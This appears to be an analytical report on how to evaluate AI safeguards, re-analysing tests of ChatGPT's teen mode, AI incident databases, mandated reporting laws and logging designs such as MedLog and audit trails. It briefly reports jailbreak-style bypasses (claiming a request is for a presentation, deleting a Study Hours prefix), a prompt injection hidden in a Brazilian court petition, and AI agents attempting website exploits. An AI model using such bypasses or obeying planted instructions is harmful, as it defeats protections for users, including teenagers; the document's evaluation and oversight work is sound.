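### Replies to 201 crisis prompts

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts needed a crisis resource, so nobody could pick those prompts afterwards to suit a conclusion. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, then recorded what each reply contained.

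| Content of the reply | Before | After | Change in points, with rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 (−19 to −1) |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% | −10 (−19 to −1) |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 (−19 to +1) |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% | −3 (−11 to +5) |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 (+1 to +13) |

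The institute gives no intervals. Those in the table treat the prompts as independent and the two rounds as separate samples. For the hotline, the margin on either side is:

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 201 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 201) ≈ 0.087, or about 9 points

On this calculation, the fall in replies with a hotline is barely distinguishable from chance, and the fall in replies with any crisis resource is not distinguishable from it. The second measure matters more for judging the launch, because the psychiatrists had marked the prompts as needing a crisis resource, not specifically a hotline. The institute stresses in its summary that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, but most of that failure predated the launch, since ChatGPT had missed 23% before it.

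The testers used the same prompts twice, so a paired analysis, based only on the prompts whose result changed, would be more precise. The institute did not publish how many prompts changed in each direction. If responses to 35 prompts stopped including a hotline and responses to 15 started including one, the interval for the fall would be about 3 to 17 percentage points.

The overall figure also combines large changes in opposite directions:

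| Topic | Replies naming a hotline, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The institute does not say how many of the 201 prompts fell under each topic, but the percentages imply a minimum. If every prompt received one reply in each round, a topic with both 63% and 3% must have had at least 30 prompts, and one with both 4% and 58% at least 24. Random variation between single replies can't plausibly explain a fall from 19 in 30 to 1 in 30, or a rise from 1 in 24 to 14 in 24. The fall for suicide and self-harm could be chance unless there were roughly 90 or more such prompts.

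Variation between whole conversations is harder to rule out. The testers sent at least some prompts within a single conversation, where an early turn can affect every later reply. If all the depression prompts were sent in one conversation, the 30 replies would provide little more information than one observation. Repeating the full set several times in each period would show how much the results vary from run to run. The institute may already have some of this data, because one 13-year-old's account received 990 prompts before the launch, and the set contains only 390 different prompts.

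A higher referral rate isn't always better. The institute's clinical experts judged that none of its 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them. Teenagers who see referrals they don't need may stop reading them.

### What else changed between the two rounds

The institute acknowledges that it could not distinguish the effects of the new settings from those of any change in the underlying model between July and late September. One such change came on 6 August, when, according to Yicai's *OpenAI：面向免费用户 将默认模型升级为GPT-5.6 LUNA* (2026), OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, meant to make it more accurate and its answers more focused. The institute's first round used Plus accounts and took place in July and early August, so most of its "before" replies probably came from the older version.

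That update could explain much of the difference between the rounds. Replies in the second round were about half as long. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. A model trained to give more focused answers might drop both the questions and the hotlines, whatever the user's age. The rise for substance use looks more like a deliberate change to one topic, but OpenAI could have made that change for adults too.

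OpenAI's public logs do not resolve the matter. A few days after the launch, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) listed nothing between the arrival of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and a revision of its written guidelines for model behaviour on 18 August, so a reader who relied on that page would have missed the August update. The next generation of models is a less likely explanation. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported a release on 3 September, during the second round. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Թողարկման նշումներ* (2026), the Armenian page of its product change log, dates the arrival of GPT-6 in ordinary chats to 7 October, after testing had ended.

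OpenAI was also running its own experiments. Late in a conversation in which a tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT presented two replies for the tester to choose between, labelled as feedback on "a new version of ChatGPT". Some of the replies the institute scored may therefore have come from a version most teenagers never received.

A detailed internal change log could settle each of these doubts:

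| Doubt | Entry that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the model change? | The model version that served each account on each day |
| Were all the teen settings active? | The date on which each setting reached each account |
| Did an experiment alter the replies? | The experiments each account was in, with start and end dates |
| Did adults get the same change? | The groups of users that received each change |

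A log showing one model version throughout would let the evaluator rule out a model update. If the log showed two versions, the evaluator would still have to run both with the same settings to find out how much each had contributed.

Even without logs, the institute could have used adult accounts as a comparison group. It used accounts registered to 19-year-olds only in the second round, and for a different purpose. If it had sent the 201 prompts from adult accounts in both rounds, it could have used difference-in-differences to remove the effect of changes that applied to all accounts. With only 201 prompts per group and round, the margin of error would have been more than 12 points either way, so it would also have needed more prompts or repeated runs.

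Company logs can't settle doubts about the scoring. The institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Raters are unlikely to disagree about whether a reply names a hotline, but they could easily differ over whether it encourages a teenager to talk to an adult. The institute could check the scoring by mixing the saved replies from both rounds, removing the dates and having two people score each one.

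### Safeguards that take time to start

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk. To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent. Testers played four teenagers in crisis. One character, a 14-year-old whose mother had died, asked for a plan to end her own life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

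When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. OpenAI has since added this to its help pages. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's view that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before the parental controls were active. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler, a member of the institute's staff, says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that alerts also failed well after the three hours had passed.

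Readers could judge how much evidence remains if they knew the number of accounts in each category. If ten accounts had working links and none produced an alert, the true alert rate could be as high as 26%. If only four had working links, it could be as high as 53%. Even these rates would be worryingly low for conversations this explicit, but they would not mean that alerts never arrive on new accounts.

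The delay also weakens the institute's explanation of the pattern. The only four alerts in its test went to parents linked to accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks, and the institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history. But those accounts had also been linked for much longer. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and then starting the conversation. OpenAI could separate them using its records of when each link became active and whether its systems flagged each conversation.

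A similar disagreement arose over age prediction. Testers spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts from the 19-year-olds' accounts about subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said that they were 13. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen mode. It replied that a prediction can take up to two weeks, during which the user gets some extra protection (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The test shows that a child can spend a week without the full teen mode, but it ended too early to show whether the system eventually works. The extra protection would also make it harder to use adults as a comparison group, because adult accounts with teenage-sounding prompts may receive part of the safeguard.

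The Youth AI Safety Institute lists the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and the social media company Pinterest among its funders, which creates possible conflicts of interest in more than one direction. The institute says that it alone controls its research and published results. It gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", so OpenAI's funding evidently did not secure a favourable rating. Readers can't check the scoring without the full set of prompts and replies.

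### How other outside tests compare

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT in 2025 using three invented 13-year-olds, whose problems were self-harm, an eating disorder and substance abuse. Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the study, describes 20 prompts for each of them and conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming that it was for a presentation or a friend. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* adds that the chatbot frequently shared helpful information, such as a crisis hotline. One round of tests like this can reveal a weakness, but judging a later safeguard requires earlier results for comparison. Rerunning the same 60 prompts after each update would provide them.

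Repeating an assessment doesn't reliably show whether a chatbot has changed if the method has changed too. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT twice in autumn 2025, but the institute warns against treating differences between those assessments and the 2026 one as changes in the product, because it had since added new kinds of tests. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) also found that chatbots handled brief exchanges much better than long conversations, so someone who compared short prompts from one year with long conversations from the next could wrongly conclude that an unchanged chatbot had got worse.

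The timing of the rounds matters too. Reuters ran both of its tests of Grok after xAI's first restrictions, so they could show whether Grok kept improving but not what the restrictions had achieved. The institute's design is better because it used matched prompts before and after a known date. This was partly luck, since the institute had already been testing ChatGPT for weeks when OpenAI announced the launch. An outsider who wants a baseline for the next safeguard has to run the same prompts regularly, before knowing what the company will change.

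### How often it happens, and to whom

Test accounts provide the strongest evidence when a single demonstration is enough. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a child instead of supplying answers. Testers found that a teenager could bypass this restriction by deleting a short prefix from the message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI did not dispute the finding and told Fried that it had intentionally provided this way out.

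The importance of the hotline results, by contrast, depends on what real teenagers write about. In the institute's set of prompts, replies about depression became far less likely to name a hotline, and replies about substance use became far more likely to. If teenagers raised only these two topics, the overall hotline rate would have risen with more than about 53% of their conversations concerning substance use, and fallen otherwise. Only OpenAI has the data to estimate the real proportions.

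OpenAI says its larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 over the period of the test. Fried reports no figures, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT showed more hotlines in total or in a larger share of conversations. Both sides could be right, because if the number of crisis conversations grew by half while the share that included a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, the number of hotlines shown would still rise by about 5%. The mix of topics could also have shifted, perhaps because schools reopened.

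On launch day, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how many families had linked their accounts and how often the alert system missed a crisis. Test accounts can help answer only the second question. Suppose 1,000 teenagers disclose a crisis and the system alerts every linked parent. If 5% of the accounts are linked, 50 parents find out, and if 40% are linked, 400 do. An outsider's tests would show no missed alerts in either case.

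Researchers also can't learn from test accounts what people do after reading a reply. ChatGPT told the institute's invented teenagers to talk to an adult more often and gave them a hotline less often. This could help or harm real teenagers, depending on how many would talk to a parent, how many would call a hotline, and whether the parent was part of the problem. To find out, researchers would need to survey teenagers or use health records, and they would need to know when each person's account received the new mode.

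## What can incident databases show?

Testers who pose as users can find out how a chatbot replies, but nobody is harmed in their conversations. Incident databases collect accounts of harm to real people. They follow the example of aviation, where, according to the AI Incident Database, better safety systems and training have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. Calculating that rate requires a nearly complete count of deaths and a count of miles traveled. AI incident databases can't produce a similar rate because they have only a small, uneven sample of harms and no record of how much people use the systems.

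### How the main collections work

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a published account of a harm involving AI, and human editors decide whether to include it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

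The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software gathers news stories about AI, and language models sort them and fill in the fields, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Six of the monitor's nine entries dated 2 December 2026 were hazards, including interviews in which Elon Musk warned of human extinction.

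The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a language model that reads the database's reports and labels each incident. Because both collections rely on the same reports, a rise in both is a single piece of evidence.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
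| Source of cases | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | News stories, sorted by language models | The AI Incident Database |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm or plausible future harm | As in the AI Incident Database |
| Main fields | Date, developer, deployer, who was harmed, system | Country, industry, who was affected, type of harm | Type of risk, cause, severity, EU risk level |
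| Size | Numbering at 1,828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,565 on 2 December 2026 | 1,600 |

The tracker's severity labels need particular caution. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can agree with experts as well as they agree with each other and still be too unreliable to show whether incidents are becoming less severe.

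All three collections are growing. The OECD monitor had about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026, so it has since added roughly 33 a day. *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new incident numbers, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 listed 148. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and then searched older local press coverage. One editor's search accounts for almost a third of the increase between the two roundups, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

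### Reports can rise while harm falls

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a safeguard cuts harms from 1,000 a year to 500, while growing press interest raises the share reported from 2% to 6%. Reports rise from 20 to 30, so the safeguard appears to have made things worse even though harms have halved. If use also doubles, from 10 million conversations to 20 million, harms per million fall from 100 to 25.

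Reports rise and fall with harms if the share of harms reported stays constant. That may be a fair assumption in quiet periods, but companies often add safeguards after a scandal, when journalists are looking hardest. As journalists lose interest, the share could drop from 6% to 2%. Reports of an unchanged 1,000 harms would then fall from 60 to 20, and a useless safeguard would seem to have prevented two-thirds of the harm.

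Percentages of all reports can mislead in a similar way, because a category's share can fall while its count rises. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the proportion of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, incidents involving image, voice and video generators grew to about half the total. If robustness failures rose from 30 in 100 reports to 40 in 200, their share would fall from 30% to 20%.

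In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate changes in harm from changes in use by estimating how much each has grown between two periods. If use grew while harm per use fell, they call the trend "mitigating" and take it as a sign that existing safeguards are working.

The test case was conversations in which Americans sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the act or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, from which the software counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the twelve entries for 2025 described individual people. Nearly all of that year's total came from the other six, one of which drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users. A company can therefore make its record look thousands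 of times worse by publishing an honest estimate.

After estimating use from other sources, Mengesha and colleagues concluded that total harm had risen and harm per use had fallen. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that any safeguard worked. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100 of whom are harmed each year, and nine million people with a tenth of the risk then join. The number of people harmed each year rises from 100 to 190, and the number per million users falls from 100 to 19, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

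### Duplicates, delays and missing versions

The AI Incident Database attaches later stories, such as news of a lawsuit, to the original incident. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become separate events. One entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement from 2025. Such repeats can distort a before-and-after comparison, because hearings and lawsuits about an old harm often come after the company has introduced its safeguard.

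Delays between an incident and its entry in the database have a similar effect. Atherton put 11 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 in a group covering chatbots and self-harm, violence or other risks to people. At least seven of those involved ChatGPT and happened before OpenAI's October 2025 update for users in distress. An analyst who counted incidents by date of entry would place all seven after the update.

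Counting by date of occurrence creates the opposite problem, since recent months look safe until the late reports arrive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses nowcasting, a correction from epidemiology. If 40% of incidents usually enter the database within three months, eight entries after three months suggest an eventual total of 20. The method depends on a stable pattern of delay, which a search like the one in Kosovo would disrupt. According to the paper, even the corrected data reflect patterns of reporting rather than true rates of harm.

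Some incident dates are guesses. When editors can't establish when a harm occurred, Atherton and McGregor let them use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the news story. Either date could make an incident that happened before a safeguard was introduced appear to have happened after it.

The record seldom shows which model version was involved, so an entry for "ChatGPT" might refer to any of dozens of versions. Even expert witnesses may not know. In October 2026, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm attempted exploits on the website of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch had not verified the models' names, so it left them out of its account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

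The database also leaves out most of a safeguard's successes. Under its rules, an event counts as a near harm if a nearby worker stops a dangerous robot by cutting the power. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard contained the event. An evaluator can therefore find cases in which such a safeguard failed, but can't tell how many times it worked.

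### What the databases are good for

One well-documented case can establish that a kind of harm exists. In May 2026, for example, someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court in order to manipulate the court's AI system. A company that had never considered this attack could start testing for it the next day. Searches of the local press are valuable because they can find such cases, even though they make incident counts unreliable.

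The databases can also help show when a problem began. The earliest confirmed case shows that it had begun by then, and a sudden cluster gives investigators a reason to look for an unannounced change to the product. An evaluator might use that date to decide where to split an interrupted time series, provided the series comes from better data.

Individual entries can lead to much more detailed evidence. When an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, in November 2026, the city published the time to the minute, the location, the number of people aboard and the manoeuvre before the collision. An investigator could match those details to the vehicle's logs. News stories rarely contain as much detail, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes criticism that the AI Incident Database's reliance on the media limits what people can learn from it about failures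 of implementation.

### What a denominator made possible

American vaccine monitoring combines open reporting with complete records. Anyone can report a suspected side effect to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). By July 1999, it had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, in infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

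Some infants would have developed the condition that week anyway. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and roughly 50 in 100,000 infants develop intussusception in a year. The number expected by coincidence within a week of a dose was therefore:

1,500,000 × (1/52) × (50/100,000) ≈ 14

Twelve reports were fewer than would be expected by chance. But nobody knew how many cases had gone unreported, so the figure could not rule out that the vaccine was causing harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending use of the vaccine while researchers investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

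The VAERS reports pointed to a real risk, but researchers needed complete records to measure it. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health care organisations that works with the CDC, links vaccination records to medical records, so researchers can count cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated infants whether or not a doctor suspected the vaccine. Later studies put the added risk at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

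A denominator can also show that an alarm is misleading. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the Food and Drug Administration received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency compared bleeding rates among new users of dabigatran and of warfarin, the older drug, using the pilot version of Sentinel, a system in which insurers and health care providers analyse their own records at its request. Bleeding was about twice as common with warfarin. Doctors had probably been more inclined to report bleeding from a new drug. But the comparison did not fully adjust for differences between patients, and a later study of older Americans found more stomach and intestinal bleeding with dabigatran and less bleeding in the brain.

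Since 2021, a federal order from vehicle regulators has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The first data release on driver assistance, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas. The regulators warned against ranking manufacturers on these figures, because the order did not require companies to report miles driven and only some cars transmit crash data automatically.

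Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage. Its researchers reported in 2024 that over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, its cars had been in about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 20 such crashes instead of about four. The company did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports that the federal order requires. The human figure depends on an estimate of how many crashes people don't report.

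These figures compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. To evaluate a software update, an analyst would need the number of crashes and miles for each version. For a chatbot, the analyst would need the number of harms and conversations for each version, ideally with conversations about a crisis counted separately.

### What the law will require companies to report

New laws will produce reports that don't depend on journalists.

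| Law | Who reports | What they report | Timing | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
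| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | Yearly | 1 July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The European dates reflect a recent amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so Article 73 will have little practical effect before those dates.

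Three of the four laws cover only very serious events. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers. Such events should be rare, which makes statistics on them almost useless. If developers reported five incidents one year and two the next, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time. None of these laws requires authorities to publish the individual reports.

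SB 243 covers a more common event and requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. But like OpenAI's count of referrals to law enforcement, that figure is hard to interpret without the number of users and of crisis conversations. A yearly total would also combine the months before and after any safeguard introduced during the year.

More reporting may follow in the United States. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes a bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, that would define terms such as "incident" and "hazard" and create a path to federal reporting. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, which companies are more willing to share because disclosure carries less legal risk. Starting there would be easier, but it would delay the data most relevant to safeguards for people in distress.

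### Fields that would link an incident to a safeguard

A later analyst could do much more with incident reports that included these fields:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time of the conversation or action | Places the incident before or after the safeguard |
| Model version and settings | Separates versions sold under one name |
| Safeguards active on the account, and whether each was triggered | Distinguishes a safeguard that failed from one the user never had |
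| Product, country and type of account | Allows comparison with groups that did not get the safeguard |
| Who reported the incident, and when | Reveals changes in reporting |
| One identifier for each underlying event | Removes duplicates |
| Type of harm and the evidence for it | Separates confirmed injuries from allegations and test results |

Older systems already collect some equivalents. The VAERS form has a field for the vaccine's lot number, which lets investigators trace a bad batch. Reports under the vehicle order have a field for the version of the automated driving system, although companies can ask the regulator not to publish it.

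Users and journalists can't supply most of these details for a chatbot. They could supply an identifier for the conversation, and the company could look up the rest if it had kept the records. The company would also have to report the amount of use, broken down in the same way. Suppose there were 30 reported incidents in five million conversations with teenagers without a safeguard, and 12 in four million with it. The rate of reported incidents would have fallen from six per million to three. An analyst would still have to check whether teenagers, parents and journalists had become less likely to report incidents.

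## What has to be recorded when a safeguard changes?

To judge a safeguard later, an evaluator needs a dated description of the change and regular counts of what happened to users before and after it. Both can be short. The table below shows a minimal record for a hypothetical safeguard in which a second model checks a chatbot's draft replies to people in crisis and rewrites the weak ones.

| What to record | Invented entry | Why an evaluator needs it |
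|---|---|---|
| Time and scope | On from 00:00 UTC, Monday 1 June 2026, in the app only | Dates the split in a time series and identifies products that could serve as a comparison |
| Versions and thresholds | Model 4.2; system prompt 31; reply check 1.0, which rewrites drafts scoring above 0.6 | Allows replay, if the company also preserved the old versions |
| Who received it, and how the company chose them | 9 million accounts; 1 million more held back until 29 June; chosen at random | Establishes whether the groups are comparable |
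| Denominators | Accounts and crisis conversations per group per week, counted by crisis detector 5 | Turns counts into rates |
| Outcome | Share of crisis conversations containing a bad reply; fixed on 18 May | Stops anyone from picking the most flattering measure afterwards |
| Grader and its errors | Grader 12, frozen; marks 80% of conversations that contain a bad reply and 2% of those that don't | Allows a correction for the grader's mistakes |
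| Stored random sample | 5,000 crisis conversations per group per week | Allows regrading, and a search for problems nobody foresaw |
| Every other change | 8 June: system prompt 32, for all accounts | Exposes rival explanations |

The company would also keep a weekly table, of which these are six rows:

| Week starting | Group | Crisis conversations | Graded | Marked bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Due to receive the check | 90,000 | 5,000 | 450 (9%) |
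| 25 May | Holdback | 10,000 | 5,000 | 450 (9%) |
| 1 June | With the check | 91,800 | 5,000 | 350 (7%) |
| 1 June | Holdback | 10,200 | 5,000 | 450 (9%) |
| 8 June | With the check | 90,900 | 5,000 | 300 (6%) |
| 8 June | Holdback | 10,100 | 5,000 | 400 (8%) |

In the group with the check, the marked share fell by 3 points between the first week and the third. The holdback group's share fell by 1 point when everyone received the new system prompt, so the check's effect in the third week was 2 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 3. Without a holdback group, an evaluator who knew about the prompt could have ended the comparison at 7 June and also found a fall of 2 points. An evaluator who had no holdback group and didn't know about the prompt would have attributed the full 3-point fall to the check.

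The grader's errors make the check's benefit look smaller than it is. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, the share of bad conversations in the third week is about 7.7% without the check and 5.1% with it. The check therefore removed a third of the bad conversations, or about 2,300 that week, although the share the grader marked as bad was only a quarter lower. This assumes that the grader is equally accurate in both groups. If the check and the grader rely on similar models, the grader may be unusually likely to miss problems in rewritten replies, so the company should measure the grader's error rates separately for each group.

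An evaluator also has to know what fraction of each group's conversations the company sampled. In the third week, the grader read about half of the holdback group's conversations and one in 18 of the other group's. Pooling the two samples would give a marked share of 7%, but the share across all users was 6.2%.

### Facebook's emergency changes in 2020

Random assignment makes two groups comparable, but an evaluator still has to know what each group received. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, a study of the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some Facebook users a feed that put the newest posts first, while the comparison group kept Facebook's algorithmic feed. During the experiment, from 24 September to 23 December, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed.

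During the experiment, Facebook's owner, Meta, made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The study did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) examined a separate dataset of news views on Facebook and found that the share from untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower from 3 November to 8 March than in the surrounding months. They argued that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the original result.

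A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. On a scale where the untrustworthy share in the newest-first feed is 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is 59.1. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8 without them, and the ordinary algorithm's advantage would be 22% instead of 41%. If the changes began on 3 November, they covered only 51 of the 91 days, and the advantage would be about 32%.

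Both figures are based on the assumptions that the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and that they did not affect the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues do not establish either assumption. They also note that the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

The original researchers replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They agreed that readers should not extend the results to algorithms from other periods, but stood by their overall conclusions. In their paper, they had already warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

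The reply is correct about what the experiment measured, but most readers want to know what Facebook's ordinary algorithm does, and they can't learn that without the dates of the emergency changes. With a full list, the researchers could have compared the two feeds separately before and after each major change. In 2024 the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes were still not public.

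People disagree about how much the researchers knew. Michael Wagner, the study's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had publicly disclosed a change to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed it widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Either way, knowing only that something had changed would not have been enough to separate the periods.

Guess and colleagues registered their plans before the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was under study could adjust its product to look better. They do not accuse Meta of doing this.

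### Recording every use

Hospitals have a similar problem with AI models whose use nobody logs consistently. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a protocol called MedLog, which creates a record each time a medical model runs. The record has nine fields:

1. A header with the time and identifiers
2. The model and its version
3. The user or program that called it
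4. The patient or other subject
5. The inputs
6. Internal artifacts, such as documents the model retrieved
7. The outputs
8. The outcomes
9. Feedback from users

Hospitals can add outcomes weeks later, because each new message carries the identifier of the original record.

The four MedLog pilots differed in what they counted as an event. An intensive care unit in Bern logged a prediction of organ failure every five minutes, whether or not it set off an alarm, producing 223,840 records for 212 admissions. In Ho Chi Minh City, a system for tetanus patients created a record only when the predicted risk passed 50%, producing 3,406 records for 15 patients. If both hospitals raised their alarm thresholds, Bern could use its log to count the deteriorating patients whom the new threshold missed. The log in Ho Chi Minh City would contain fewer alerts and, on its own, no information about the patients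 missed.

The Bern records also led to a change in the system. Doctors had complained about alarms just after admission, and the log confirmed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, so the hospital stopped sending doctors alerts during that hour. An analyst who later counted the alerts reaching doctors could see a fall of about a sixth, even though the patients and the model had not changed. The analyst would need a dated record of the new rule to explain the fall, but MedLog's core fields describe single runs of a model, not changes of policy.

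Even a detailed log cannot replace a comparison group. At a hospital in Bern, doctors ordered a blood test for lactate within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar moments without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that a patient's decline could have prompted both the alarm and the test. The hospital was running a randomised trial of the alarms, but the logs covered only patients whose doctors could receive them. If the hospital had also logged predictions for the other patients without showing them to doctors, the researchers could have compared how often doctors in each group ordered the test at the same predicted risk.

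Changes outside the organisation can also matter. At Mount Sinai in New York, researchers combined an archive of severe weather with records from a model that predicts missed appointments. On severe-weather days, the rate of missed appointments was 5.46 percentage points higher on average, and the model's predictions were less accurate. A hospital that introduced reminder calls in a stormy month could easily underestimate their benefit.

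MedLog lets hospitals save storage by keeping full traces during pilots and after major updates, and only random or risk-triggered samples at other times. They can also delete detailed traces sooner than summaries. This tracing schedule is sensible for spotting new faults, but it is a poor basis for before-and-after comparisons if the fuller tracing starts on the day of the update. With 1,000 random traces from before the update and 100,000 from after, the margin of error on the estimated change is about five times as wide as with 50,500 from each period. Starting the fuller tracing a few weeks before a planned update would largely solve this problem.

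### Recording every change

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log design that covers changes and decisions as well as individual requests. The log records events such as a new prompt template, a change in rollout scope, an approval, a temporary exemption from a rule, or an incident. Each entry gives the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, data and deployment.

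Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With an audit trail, investigators could look up which model, prompt and settings were active, which customers had access and who had approved the release. In many companies, they write, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and emails. They built a small software library to show that developers can add an audit trail with little extra code.

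The researchers acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If bad mortgage advice became less common in the week after a new prompt was introduced, the trail would show when the prompt changed, but the evaluator would still need the rates of bad advice for customers with and without the new prompt. Labeling every conversation with the identifier of the deployment that produced it would link those rates to the audit trail.

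### Making later edits visible

A company that keeps its own change log could rewrite it, for example by moving the start of a safeguard to the week after an embarrassing failure. Tamper-evident logs make such edits detectable. For each entry, software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and the next entry stores it:

prevᵢ = H(entryᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. An insider could recalculate every later hash, so someone outside the company must hold a copy of a recent hash.

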